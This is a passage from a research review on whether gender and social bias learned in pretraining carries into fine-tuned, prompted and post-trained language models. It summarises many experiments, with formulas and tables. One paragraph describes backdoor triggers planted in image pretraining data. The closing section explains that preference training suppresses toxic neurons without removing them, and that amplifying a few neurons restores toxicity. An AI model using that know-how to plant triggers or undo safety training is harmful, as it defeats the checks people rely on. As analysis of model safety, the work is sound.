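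*Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to a paired design, measuring bias both in the model itself and in downstream tasks after each round of debiasing. It applies both kinds of test to BERT and GPT-2, but only tests of the model itself to Llama-3.2-1B, the newest model it covers. These tests compare the probabilities of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences and do not involve a new head.

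## Does bias in a pretrained model reach the tasks built on it?

The head-retraining tests showed that a new head can use gender information that fine-tuning left in an encoder, but not how much of a task's bias comes from pretraining and how much from the task's own data. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) gave the name "bias transfer hypothesis" to the idea that bias acquired in pretraining carries over into later tasks. In the strong form of the hypothesis, this bias mostly determines the harm a model does in those tasks, while in the weak form it contributes to that harm. These labels are not settled, since Steed and colleagues call the "mostly determined" claim a weaker version in one place and test much the same claim as the "strong" hypothesis in another.

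The case for cleaning representations depends on which form is true. If the strong form holds, one team could clean a widely used pretrained model and make every system built on it fairer. If only the weak form holds, cleaning helps with some tasks, but developers still have to work on each task's data. If pretraining bias never reached later tasks, removing it would not make shortlists fairer, although a model that writes stereotyped text would still cause representational harm.

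### Changing the model before fine-tuning

Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on two tasks. The first was predicting occupations from the biographies with pronouns removed. For each occupation, they divided the true positive rate for people called "she" in the original biography by the rate for people called "he". The second was detecting toxic comments, using just under 130,000 Wikipedia discussion comments labelled by humans. They took fifty identity terms, such as "gay" and "Muslim", and measured how often the classifier flagged harmless comments containing each term as toxic, relative to harmless comments in general.

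They also needed a measure of intrinsic bias for each task. For occupations, they used sentences such as "She is a nurse" and computed

bias = log(p_she / π_she) − log(p_he / π_he)

where p is the probability the model gives to the sentence and π is the probability when the occupation is masked. Dividing by π removes any general preference for one pronoun. If the word "nurse" doubles the probability for "she" and halves it for "he", the bias is log 2 − log 0.5 = 1.39. For identity terms, they had RoBERTa complete sentences about, say, a gay person or a Muslim sibling, and a sentiment classifier scored how negative the twenty likeliest completions were.

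Then they altered the pretrained model in several ways, fine-tuned each version, and compared it with the unaltered one. They used the SentDebias method to subtract gender-related directions from the vectors, at up to 50 times the standard strength. They added random noise to the word vectors. They also fine-tuned a RoBERTa with random weights instead of pretrained ones. The table gives the correlation between each altered model's biases and those of the unaltered model, across occupations or identity terms.

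| Change before fine-tuning | Biographies: intrinsic | Biographies: extrinsic | Comments: intrinsic | Comments: extrinsic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace removal at 50 times strength | 0.87 | 0.96 | – | – |
| Uniform noise | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| No pretraining | −0.08 | 0.93 | −0.21 | 0.64 |

The model in the last row was not pretrained, so it starts with none of RoBERTa's associations between pronouns and jobs. After fine-tuning, it still favours men and women in almost the same occupations as the pretrained model does, so it must have learned this from the biographies.

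A correlation doesn't measure the size of the gaps, so it needs checking against the gaps themselves. If a method cut gaps of 20, 10 and −10 points to 10, 5 and −5, the correlation between the old and new gaps would be 1 even though the bias had halved. In the biographies, the gaps barely changed. After subspace removal, the classifier's chance of recognising a surgeon was still 1.3 times as high for men as for women. De-Arteaga and colleagues' word-count classifier, which had no pretraining, showed the same ratio.

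The results were less clear for the comments. Adding noise or skipping pretraining modestly reduced the median bias, but the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", stayed the same or grew. The model without pretraining was also much less accurate (67.4% against 94.3%), so its different pattern of errors may partly reflect a general loss of ability. The difference in accuracy was smaller for the biographies (80.4% against 86.3%).

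The subspace-removal experiment may have left intrinsic bias in the model, which could partly explain why extrinsic bias survived. In *How Far Can It Go?*, Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) point out that SentDebias edits a model's output vectors but not its inner layers, so a test based on pronoun probabilities may show a fall in bias even if the bias remains inside the model. They trained a classifier to distinguish the vectors of words like "she" from those of words like "he", then applied it to stereotyped words such as "nurse" and "engineer". In one model, ALBERT-large, the classifier assigned these words to the stereotypical gender almost as accurately after SentDebias as before, though with less confidence. The comparison with the model without pretraining does not have this problem, so it is better evidence against the strong form.

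### How much the task data explain

In the unaltered RoBERTa, intrinsic and extrinsic bias do go together, with a correlation of 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for identity terms. Steed and colleagues suspected a common cause, since web text used for pretraining and web biographies used for fine-tuning both reflect who holds which job. They tested this with a regression:

log(true positive ratio) = β₀ + β₁ × intrinsic bias + β₂ × share of she/her biographies + controls

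The controls account for differences between the altered models and between sentence templates. If the strong form were true, β₁ should be larger than β₂.

For the biographies, the link with intrinsic bias was far weaker. A rise of ten percentage points in an occupation's share of she/her biographies went with a 6.5% rise in the true positive ratio. A fall of 0.3 in intrinsic bias, which is what debiasing achieved for nurses, went with a rise of only 0.5%. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the bias carried over, since the classifier did better on women in jobs that RoBERTa associated less with women. In the unaltered model, intrinsic bias explained 3% of the variation in the ratio. Adding the share of she/her biographies raised this to 50% and turned the coefficient on intrinsic bias from positive to negative. The original correlation therefore seems to come from the common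 cause.

Steed and colleagues draw the same conclusion for the comments, but their figures support it less well. A rise of 0.1 in negative sentiment towards a group, about one standard deviation, went with a 3.7% rise in false positives. A rise of ten points in the share of a term's mentions that are toxic went with a 6.3% rise. The second figure is larger, but comparing the two requires knowing how much the toxic share normally varies between terms. More importantly, if the task data were the common cause, controlling for them should shrink the coefficient on intrinsic bias. In the unaltered model it barely changed, from 0.569 to 0.568. With another measure of intrinsic bias it fell from 0.399 to 0.292 and was no longer statistically significant, though that test had only fifty data points. For toxic comments, RoBERTa's bias from pretraining therefore appears to have an effect that the task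 data do not explain, as the weak form predicts.

The regression also indicates that fine-tuning largely replaced the model's associations between pronouns and jobs with new ones. When Steed and colleagues repeated the pronoun test after fine-tuning on the biographies, the model's bias before fine-tuning no longer predicted the result, but the share of she/her biographies strongly did.

### Scrubbing and rebalancing the task data

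If most of the bias comes from the task data, changing those data should reduce it. Steed and colleagues first subsampled the task data to balance the pronouns within each occupation. The resulting biases correlated with the originals at 0.94 and hardly changed in size. They then deleted comments that mentioned identity terms. The pretrained model's pattern of bias correlated with the original at 0.99 when they deleted only the toxic ones, and at 0.93 when they deleted all of them.

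The picture changes when the deletions are combined with skipping pretraining. These are the correlations with the original pattern of bias against identity terms:

| | All comments kept | All mentions of identity terms removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1 (the original) | 0.93 |
| Not pretrained | 0.64 | 0.09 |

The model learns similar bias from pretraining and from the task data, so removing one source leaves much of the pattern in place. Only the model that had neither pretraining nor comments about these groups lost the pattern. An experiment that removes bias from only one source will therefore make that source look unimportant.

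Scrubbing fails in a pretrained model because training changes a word's vector only in response to examples that contain the word. If "gay" never appears in the fine-tuning data, its vector stays close to where pretraining left it. Steed and colleagues found that their classifier labelled a comment toxic when its only word was "gay". Deleting only the toxic comments should have worked better, since the harmless ones remain as counterexamples, but identity terms are rare in this dataset, so there may have been too few counterexamples. Yet even a small number of mentions was enough to give the model without pretraining the same biases as the pretrained one.

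Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated both tasks with BERT and got broadly the same results, including the failure of rebalancing. They then scrubbed the biographies more thoroughly. They used BERT's own vectors to find frequent words close to "he" or "she", checked by hand that the words were related to gender, and deleted the top 75. This reduced bias in the pretrained model for every occupation. A second method, which scored each word by its position along a gender direction in a different set of word vectors, gave similar reductions. Scrubbing can therefore reduce bias in a pretrained model if it removes proxies as well as pronouns. Baksi and colleagues show the reductions as distributions and do not report whether deleting the words made the classifiers less accurate.

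Rebalancing failed for Steed and colleagues, but subsampling clearly reduced the gaps for Orgad and colleagues. Both groups used RoBERTa. One difference is that Steed and colleagues used biographies with the pronouns removed. When pronouns are present, balancing stops "she" from predicting the job, which may account for much of the improvement that Orgad and colleagues saw. Steed and colleagues also suggest that rebalancing failed because it changes how often women appear in an occupation but not the sentences about them.

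### Relearning bias during training

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) had already seen a model regain bias they had removed before training, in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*. They trained coreference systems and measured how much the score for linking an occupation to a pronoun changed when "he" became "she". One system started with pretrained word vectors and kept adjusting them during training. Its bias was 2.95 without debiasing, and removing the gender component from the vectors before training lowered it by only 15%, to 2.50.

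To find out whether the component had come back, they removed it again after training. Bias fell further, to 1.38, so the occupation words must have regained a gender component. The second removal also lowered accuracy (F1) by 2.3 points, because the later layers had learned to work with the vectors as they were before it. Counterfactual augmentation of the task data did better than either removal, reducing bias by 68% while lowering F1 by 0.08 points.

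A second coreference system kept its word vectors fixed during training. Debiasing the vectors beforehand cut bias by 32%, about twice as much as in the system that could adjust them. The systems differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that training can partly undo debiasing when it can change the vectors. Debiasing the fixed vectors still left about two-thirds of the bias, and adding counterfactual augmentation brought the total reduction to 83%.

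Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, tested relearning on a larger scale. They debiased each of seven versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT in three ways: further training on counterfactual text, extra dropout, and pushing gender information out of the hidden layers. All three methods generally lowered scores on three tests of intrinsic bias. They then fine-tuned the debiased models on three tasks. Bias fell in sentence similarity but rose for many models in occupation prediction and natural language inference.

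Kaneko and colleagues measured extrinsic bias every 500 training steps in two of the models. The bias grew on all three tasks, whether or not the model had been debiased beforehand. They distinguish two ways a model can learn bias from task data. The text may contain a stereotype, or a neutral text may have a biased label, as when "A nurse is walking" is labelled as entailing "A woman is walking".

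They offer two explanations for the better result on sentence similarity. That dataset is small, with 5,700 examples against 251,000 biographies and 392,700 inference pairs, so fine-tuning has less time to change the model. It also has the mildest imbalance between masculine and feminine words. Their word counts support the first explanation, at least for the difference from occupation prediction. Masculine words outnumber feminine ones by 1.6 to 1 in the similarity data and 1.7 to 1 in the biographies, but there are 44 times as many biographies. The inference data is both larger and more imbalanced, at 2.5 to 1, so either explanation could account for its difference from sentence similarity. The three tasks also use different bias measures, and nobody varied the amount of data within one task, so the first explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

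Relearning also helps explain why intrinsic scores are poor guides to extrinsic ones. Kaneko and colleagues ranked their 28 models by each kind of score and compared the rankings. Before fine-tuning on the task data, the rank correlations ran from −0.20 to 0.53, and only two of the nine were statistically significant. They report that in 2021 Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found weak or negative correlations for older, fixed word vectors, using WEAT as the intrinsic test and coreference and hate-speech detection as the tasks. A correlation may be low because the bias does not transfer, or because the two tests measure different things, such as career stereotypes and insults. A low correlation is therefore weaker evidence against transfer than an experiment that changes the pretrained model and measures the result.

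Jin and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in 2021. According to Steed and colleagues, Jin's team found that an intermediate round of fine-tuning with bias mitigation could reduce bias in later tasks. Kaneko and colleagues object that the evidence came from one model and two gender datasets. The finding need not contradict the others, because an intermediate round of fine-tuning can replace associations from pretraining just as a final round can. How long the benefit lasts should depend on what the model learns from the next dataset.

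Tokpo and colleagues combined the two kinds of intervention. They debiased BERT-large and ALBERT-large in three ways and fine-tuned them on the biographies and on toxic comments, using the original data, scrubbed data or data with counterfactual copies. None of the three debiasing methods significantly reduced the true positive rate gap on its own. Changing the task data did, and the gaps were smallest when counterfactual data was used in both pretraining and fine-tuning. Debiasing the pretrained model thus had an additional benefit once the task data no longer reintroduced the bias.

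The result also depends on the extrinsic measure. SentDebias did little to reduce the true positive rate gap, but it significantly reduced how much a classifier's predictions changed when the gendered words in a test example were swapped. A model that reacts less to "she" and "he" can still rely on proxies for gender, and so recognise a smaller share of the women in an occupation than of the men.

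### Evidence from image models

*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) tested whether bias in pretrained image classifiers persists after fine-tuning. It used backdoor attacks, which plant a visual trigger in some training images so that the model links the trigger to a particular class. Planting the trigger in a few pretraining images was sometimes enough to make the bias appear after fine-tuning, in certain settings even when the fine-tuning data had been explicitly debiased. The paper also reports that bias transferred with features that occur naturally in photographs, and in many real-world settings.

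Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, studied two kinds of bias: misleading correlations between a sensitive attribute and the task, and the underrepresentation of a group. They too found that fine-tuned models can inherit bias from pretraining, but relatively minor changes to the fine-tuning data corrected it, often with a negligible effect on performance.

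Both studies found inheritance, which supports the weak form, but they differ on how easily fine-tuning removes it. A planted trigger is an extreme case because ordinary task images may never contain it, leaving the model no examples from which to unlearn the link. This resembles the pretrained classifier whose fine-tuning data never contained the word "gay". Gender and other visible attributes appear in many task images, so a developer can change their proportions to give the model examples that contradict what it learned in pretraining. If this explanation is right, adding counterexamples to a task dataset should reduce bias more than deleting all trace of a group.

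### Prompting without changing the weights

Prompting gives a model an instruction, and perhaps a few worked examples, without changing its weights. If fine-tuning weakens the link between pretraining bias and task bias by teaching the model new associations, the link should be stronger under prompting.

*The Gaps between Pre-train and Downstream Settings in Bias Evaluation and Debiasing* correlates three intrinsic tests of gender bias with bias in question answering, natural language inference and coreference resolution, using eight small language models with 61 to 256 million parameters. The nine correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.25 with fine-tuning and from 0.29 to 0.44 with prompting. With only eight models, none of these correlations is statistically significant. Prompting gave the higher correlation in all nine comparisons, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they all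 use the same eight models.

The paper also found that prompting the models to avoid stereotypes changed their final hidden states less than debiasing them by fine-tuning did. Cosine similarity to the original states was 0.73 to 0.87 after prompting and 0.51 to 0.66 after fine-tuning. One would expect this difference if the associations remain in the model after prompting.

In *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024), Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues at Apple found much higher correlations in larger models. They tested Mistral 7B, Falcon 40B and two sizes of Llama 3 on WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun. In half of them the pronoun could refer to either person, as in "The mechanic called the nurse because she was late". For each occupation, selection bias is the rate at which the model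 picks it when the pronoun is male minus the rate when the pronoun is female. If a model picks "mechanic" for 80% of male pronouns and 30% of female ones, the bias is 50 points.

They measured this first by having the models continue a text and then by asking them a multiple-choice question with the option "Unknown". The table shows the average size of the bias in points and, in brackets, the correlation with the pattern in plain text completion.

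| Model | Text completion | Question only | Question with three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9 | 27.8 (0.98) | 25.7 (0.97) |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.0 | 9.9 (0.94) | 11.2 (0.94) |
| Falcon 40B | 29.5 | 28.2 (0.97) | 27.1 (0.95) |

The pattern of bias carried over almost perfectly, but the amount of bias changed. In Llama 3 70B, the question format reduced the bias by more than half, while the correlation stayed at 0.94.

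These correlations are not directly comparable with the low ones from fine-tuning studies. Kaneko and colleagues tested whether models with more intrinsic bias also have more extrinsic bias, while the Apple researchers tested whether the same occupations lean the same way within one model. Steed and colleagues' correlation of 0.43 is more comparable to Apple's, but it connects two different tasks, whereas the Apple experiments gave the same model the same sentences in two formats. Using one measure for both formats avoids the mismatch in earlier work but also makes a high correlation more likely, so some of the difference between 0.43 and 0.94 probably comes from the test itself.

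Mackraz and colleagues also tried to shift the bias with instructions. Asking Llama 3 8B for an answer that promotes gender equality lowered the bias from 27.8 to 25.8 points, and asking for a misogynistic answer raised it to 32.8. In Llama 3 70B, even the best fairness instruction they tried raised the bias from 9.9 to 11.8 when the prompt contained no examples. Across all models and instructions, the correlation with text completion never fell below 0.92.

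*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to other groups and stronger prompts. On a question-answering test, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age and 0.99 for socioeconomic status, but fell as low as 0.42 for nationality and 0.47 for sexual orientation. The results for gender also held in versions of Mistral and Falcon without instruction tuning, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, so instruction tuning does not explain them. Giving Llama 3 8B a hundred examples that contradicted stereotypes, weighted towards the occupations where it was most biased, reduced its average bias to 15.1 points and left the correlation at 0.91.

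Two kinds of prompt broke the pattern in some models. The first replaces the relevant terms with neutral placeholders, then repeats the question with the original words. In Llama 3 8B it cut the bias to 5.7 points and the correlation to 0.69, but in the other three models the correlation stayed between 0.88 and 0.95. The second states the opposite stereotype, for instance that most people in a job usually held by women are men. It cut the bias in Llama 3 8B to 9.3 points and reversed its direction, with a correlation of −0.47. A stronger version, with "all" in place of "most", reversed the pattern in three models but left Falcon's correlation at 0.87.

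Sivakumar and colleagues make no claim about causes, and their experiments do not alter the pretrained model the way Steed and colleagues did. Still, a prompted model has no task-specific training from which to learn a bias, so any stereotype in its answers that the prompt does not supply must come from its weights. How strongly a given prompt brings out the stereotype remains an open question, and the results show that this can vary a great deal.

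### When to expect transfer

A simplified calculation shows how these findings can fit together. Suppose a model's link between gender and a job is a single number that begins at w₀ after pretraining, and that the task data favour a value of w*. If each training step closes a fraction r of the distance between them, then after t steps the link is

w_t = w* + (1 − r)^t (w₀ − w*)

The fraction r depends on the learning rate and on how often the relevant feature appears in the task data. If the feature never appears, r is zero. The table compares a biased pretrained model (w₀ = 0.8) with a cleaned one (w₀ = 0), with r = 0.01 wherever the feature is present.

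| Adaptation | Biased at the start | Cleaned at the start |
|---|---|---|
| No weight updates | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Biased task data (w* = 0.5), 100 steps | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Biased task data, 1,000 steps | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Balanced task data (w* = 0), 100 steps | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Balanced task data, 1,000 steps | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Feature absent from the task data | 0.80 | 0.00 |

With plenty of biased task data, both models end up equally biased. The biography experiments had that much data, so debiasing the encoder beforehand should have little effect there. The pretrained model's bias matters more when task data is scarce, which would explain why the effect of debiasing lasted better in the small sentence-similarity task. A developer with a few hundred labelled CVs therefore has more reason to worry about bias in the pretrained model than one with a few hundred thousand.

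Prompting does not update a model's weights, so a prompted model should reproduce the pattern of its pretraining bias unless the prompt counteracts it. A fine-tuned model should likewise keep its pretraining bias about a group that the task data never mention. Deleting identity terms from the task data protects a model without pretraining, but a pretrained model keeps whatever it had already learned about the group.

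The calculation overstates how much balanced data helps. It predicts that enough training on balanced data removes the bias, as Wang and Russakovsky found for images, but Steed and colleagues found that balancing the biographies barely helped. A real model stores the link between gender and a job in many features, and equal numbers of men and women do not guarantee that each of those features stops predicting the job.

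## Does safety training remove stereotypes from chat models or only from their answers?

Developers turn a pretrained language model into a chat assistant through post-training, which also discourages it from insulting or stereotyping people. Unlike a prompt, post-training changes the model's weights, so it could remove stereotyped associations. It could also leave them in place and teach the model not to express them.

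### What post-training rewards

Post-training usually begins with imitation, as the developer fine-tunes the model on good answers to many kinds of request. Training on preferences comes next. The developer collects pairs of answers to the same request, marks the better one in each pair, and trains the model to favour answers of that kind. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examine in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, minimises

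loss = −log σ(β log P − β log N)

Here P is the probability the model gives to the preferred answer, divided by the probability it gave that answer before preference training. N is the same ratio for the rejected answer, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and cuts the probability of the rejected answer to a tenth of what it was, the loss falls to 0.55 when β = 0.1.

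Training can change only the output probabilities in this formula. Suppose the rejected answer assumes that a nurse is a woman. The loss falls by the same amount whether the model stops associating women with nursing or keeps the association and learns to write "they" when answering similar requests. The developer's examples also cover only some situations, and the model may still use the association in others.

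### Direct questions and word pairs

Post-training looks successful on direct tests. One question in BBQ, a widely used multiple-choice test, describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a cab and asks who was uncomfortable using the phone. The story gives no clue, so the right answer is that it can't be determined. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, report that GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" on 98% of such questions.

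They then turned the Implicit Association Test into a prompt. It gives the model a shuffled list of words, such as "wedding" and "office", and tells it to write one of two names, "Julia" or "Ben", after each. The score is

bias = (share of Julia's words that fit the female stereotype) + (share of Ben's words that fit the male stereotype) − 1

The bias score runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no stereotyping. In one run with school subjects, GPT-4 assigned seven subjects to "girl", five of them in the arts and humanities, and seven to "boy", five of them scientific, which gives a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another run, it assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black", which gives the maximum score of 1.

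Bai and colleagues tested eight chat models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and three sizes of Llama 2, and found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. The exceptions were Asian and Hispanic names, and for sexual orientation the models leaned in favour of gay people. Larger models tended to show more bias.

When a model must choose between two names, it has little information to use except which words usually go together. The test therefore detects whether a model has learned an association, but not whether the model would act on that association. Bai and colleagues do not want every model to score zero, since a model without these associations might be unable to recognise a stereotype.

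For this reason, the researchers added a decision test. For example, a model first writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then recommends which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. The models again made stereotypical choices more often than chance, though the bias was weaker than in the word-pairing test. They refused to answer about 20% of the decision prompts but none of the word-pairing prompts. Evidently, the training that leads to refusals did not extend to word lists.

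GPT-4 was much less biased when it assessed one person at a time. When asked whether female students should study science, it answered yes 91% of the time, compared with 100% for the humanities. A tool that scores each CV separately might therefore show less bias than one that ranks candidates against each other.

Each extra point of word-pairing bias multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7, enough to raise a 50% chance to 73%. The link is probably weaker than this suggests, because Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 do both tasks in one prompt, so the word pairs were already in the text when it made its decision. The decisions also closely mirrored the word lists, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation.

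None of this shows that the association exists inside GPT-4, whose internal vectors OpenAI does not publish. Bai and colleagues instead applied a version of WEAT to vectors from two OpenAI embedding models. The scores correlated with GPT-4's word-pairing bias at 0.36 across individual prompts and 0.72 across stereotypes. Similar training text could explain both the embedding scores and GPT-4's bias, so the correlation is weak evidence about GPT-4's own representations.

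### Stereotypes in stories

Models from 2026 do even better on direct questions. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) report in *StereoTales* that Claude Opus 4.6 scores 99.7% on BBQ. They looked for stereotypes in longer texts instead. They had 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one attribute of the main character, such as religion or income, and gave a situation, such as a job interview. Three language models then extracted the character's other attributes from the story.

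An association counted if it was statistically significant and had a "lift" of at least 2, where

lift = P(trait given the fixed characteristic) / P(trait)

If 5% of all characters worked in finance but 15% of the Jewish ones did, the lift would be 3. A panel of 247 people in the UK rated how harmful the associations were, and each association received about eight ratings.

Each model produced 20 to 45 associations that the panel considered harmful, alongside around 200 benign ones. All 23 models linked non-binary characters with the arts, 12 linked Jewish characters with finance, and three linked women with administrative jobs. A single story with a Jewish banker is unremarkable, so a reader or a filter checking one answer at a time would miss the pattern.

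These counts do not measure how common the stereotypes are, because a trait that rises from 1% to 2% of characters has the same lift as one that rises from 30% to 60%. The threshold for harm also depends on the raters, who judged it harmful to link being conservative with being retired. Le Jeune and colleagues did not compare the models with their versions before post-training, so the results show which stereotypes remain but not how much post-training removed.

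About half of the harmful associations a model produced appeared in no more than two of the ten languages. In English, for example, models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as less educated. The number of harmful associations varied only modestly between languages, so there is little sign that post-training works much better in some languages than in others. But a developer who tests only in English will miss many of the stereotypes that appear in other languages.

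The models could also recognise many of these stereotypes. When they rated the same associations for harm, their average ratings correlated with people's at 0.62. They rated stereotypes about gender as more harmful than people did, and stereotypes about age, income, education and religion as less harmful. Education and income were among the characteristics with the most harmful associations in the stories. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that post-training has concentrated on the groups that fairness research has traditionally studied.

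### Have newer models improved?

There is good evidence that post-training changes behaviour. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) gave 77 language models openings such as "We are" to complete. Nearly all the models without post-training wrote completions that favoured the speaker's own group and disparaged others, but only some of the post-trained models did.

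The evidence that each generation improves on the last is weaker. Scores on BBQ have risen almost to the maximum, but Le Jeune and colleagues found no difference in the stories between small and large models. The models that users ranked higher in a public comparison even produced slightly more harmful associations.

A model can score better on BBQ without any change to its weights. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Persona Thinking for Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models*, had Llama 3.1 70B answer the questions from several social perspectives and then reconcile its answers. Its average bias score fell from 0.031 to 0.005.

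Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word-pairing test on models released in 2024 and 2025, using fifteen stereotypes that had shown consistent bias in the original study. They ran it with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer:

| Model | Bias without reasoning | Bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
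| GPT-4.1 (without), o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The original finding held in the newer models when they answered directly. With reasoning, bias fell by about two-thirds in the GPT and Claude models and hardly at all in the others. The GPT figures come from two different models, so differences in training may explain part of the drop in GPT's bias. Claude Opus 4.1 was tested both ways, and its score without reasoning shows that it has the associations, so post-training cannot have removed them, despite its low score with reasoning.

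Apsel and Jones also tested words such as "cause", which is neutral in meaning but tends to appear near words for bad things. Reasoning did not reduce these non-social associations, so it doesn't seem to suppress learned associations in general. The GPT and Claude models may instead have learned in post-training to correct for social stereotypes when they can reason.

The usual word-pairing prompt allows no output beyond the pairs, so a model cannot reason or comment in its answer. *Could you be wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its pairs when asked about them afterwards. In contrast, GPT-4 largely failed to detect bias when Bai and colleagues had it review its own answers. Reasoning does not always help either. In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (2026), Jia, Wen and colleagues found implicit bias in all ten models they tested,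 and reasoning did not significantly reduce it. Stronger associations also predicted discriminatory choices in simulated medical decisions.

### What longer reasoning measures

In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) adapted the human Implicit Association Test by replacing reaction time with the number of tokens (word fragments) in a model's written reasoning. They instructed the model to categorise men as related to career and women as related to family, or the reverse, and then gave it a name to categorise. In the paper's illustration, putting "Steve" under "career" took 64 reasoning tokens, while "family" took 192.

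Of five models from 2025, four (o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B) used more tokens for the counter-stereotypical pairing in most of ten such tests. The average increase for o3-mini was 53%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the reverse in the race and gender tests, using about 67 more tokens for the stereotypical pairing of men with career and women with family.

Differences in word frequency are unlikely to explain these results. The same names appear under both instructions, so a rare name should lengthen the reasoning in both conditions. Each condition has eight men's and eight women's names, so "career" and "family" are each the correct answer equally often. The conditions do differ in how often the paired ideas occur together in ordinary text, but models learn associations from such co-occurrence.

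All five models also used more tokens when they had to go against a non-social association by pairing flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that models reason for longer when their later reasoning conflicts with their first guess about the answer. If the first guess for "Steve" is "career", an instruction to answer "family" creates such a conflict. The extra tokens then suggest that the model has learned the stereotype, but not that it makes worse decisions, since it can still follow the instruction.

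Claude's results show that token counts reflect both associations and caution. Lee and Lai suggest that safety training led Claude to examine stereotypical pairings more closely. The pattern of refusals fits this explanation, as 84% of Claude's came under the stereotypical instruction, while 85% of o3-mini's came under the counter-stereotypical one. Nearly all refusals concerned race, and Lee and Lai excluded refusals from the main comparison. On age, Claude, like the other models, used more tokens for the counter-stereotypical pairing.

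Claude's reasoning mentioned "IAT", the abbreviation for the Implicit Association Test, 1,231 times under the counter-stereotypical instruction and 441 times under the stereotypical one. If recognising the test made Claude reason for longer, its reasoning should have been longer under the counter-stereotypical instruction, but it was shorter. This shorter reasoning is thus not evidence that Claude associates women with careers, or that it lacks the usual stereotype.

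### The weights before and after preference training

Word pairs, simulated decisions, stories and token counts are all outputs. Researchers need access to a model's weights to find out what post-training changes inside it. The studies of model internals therefore use open models, all from 2024 or earlier, and it is uncertain whether their findings hold for the chat models of 2026.

Lee and colleagues studied toxic language in GPT-2 medium, a small model with 355 million parameters. Each of its layers contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron has a "key" vector k and a "value" vector v. When a representation x reaches the layer, the neurons together add

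Σ φ(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

to it. The function φ is close to zero for clearly negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. A neuron therefore adds a large multiple of v only when x points in roughly the direction of k.

For "A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms", researchers trained a probe to recognise toxic comments and looked for value vectors pointing in the same direction as the probe. Some of these vectors made swear words and insults more likely. The researchers then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO) to pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, which lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208.

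The toxic value vectors barely changed, and every set of weights in the network had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. Many small changes in earlier layers together shifted x so that it activated the toxic neurons less. For example, if k · x was 2 before training, a shift that lowers it to 0 stops the neuron from adding anything, although v is still there.

Lee and colleagues also reversed the effect. They multiplied the keys of seven toxic neurons by ten, which amplified any remaining activation, and the toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its original level. The model's ability to predict ordinary text was unaffected. They suspect that the weights changed so little because preference training discourages large departures from the original model. But that constraint applies to output probabilities, so it limits changes to the weights only indirectly.

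Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, showed that toxic neurons explain only part of DPO's effect. In the original versions of GPT-2 medium and three larger models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B, they changed only the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons, setting them to their values after DPO. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the fall in toxicity. Most of the effect came from small shifts across all the neurons, including greater activation of some that push away from toxic language. But the value vectors after training again had a similarity of 0.99 to those before it.

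The restored toxicity is better evidence that the content survived than the similarity of 0.99, because amplifying those seven neurons would not have brought the insults back if their value vectors no longer promoted them. The similarity does not prove survival, since small changes can add up to a large effect. This resembles superficial debiasing in classifiers, where a new head brings back bias that no longer appeared in the old head's predictions.

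The result may not extend to stereotypes. Swear words are distinct items in a model's vocabulary, so researchers can find the neurons that promote them. A link between women and nursing involves ordinary words that the model needs for many other purposes, so preference training might affect it differently.

### Representing race less

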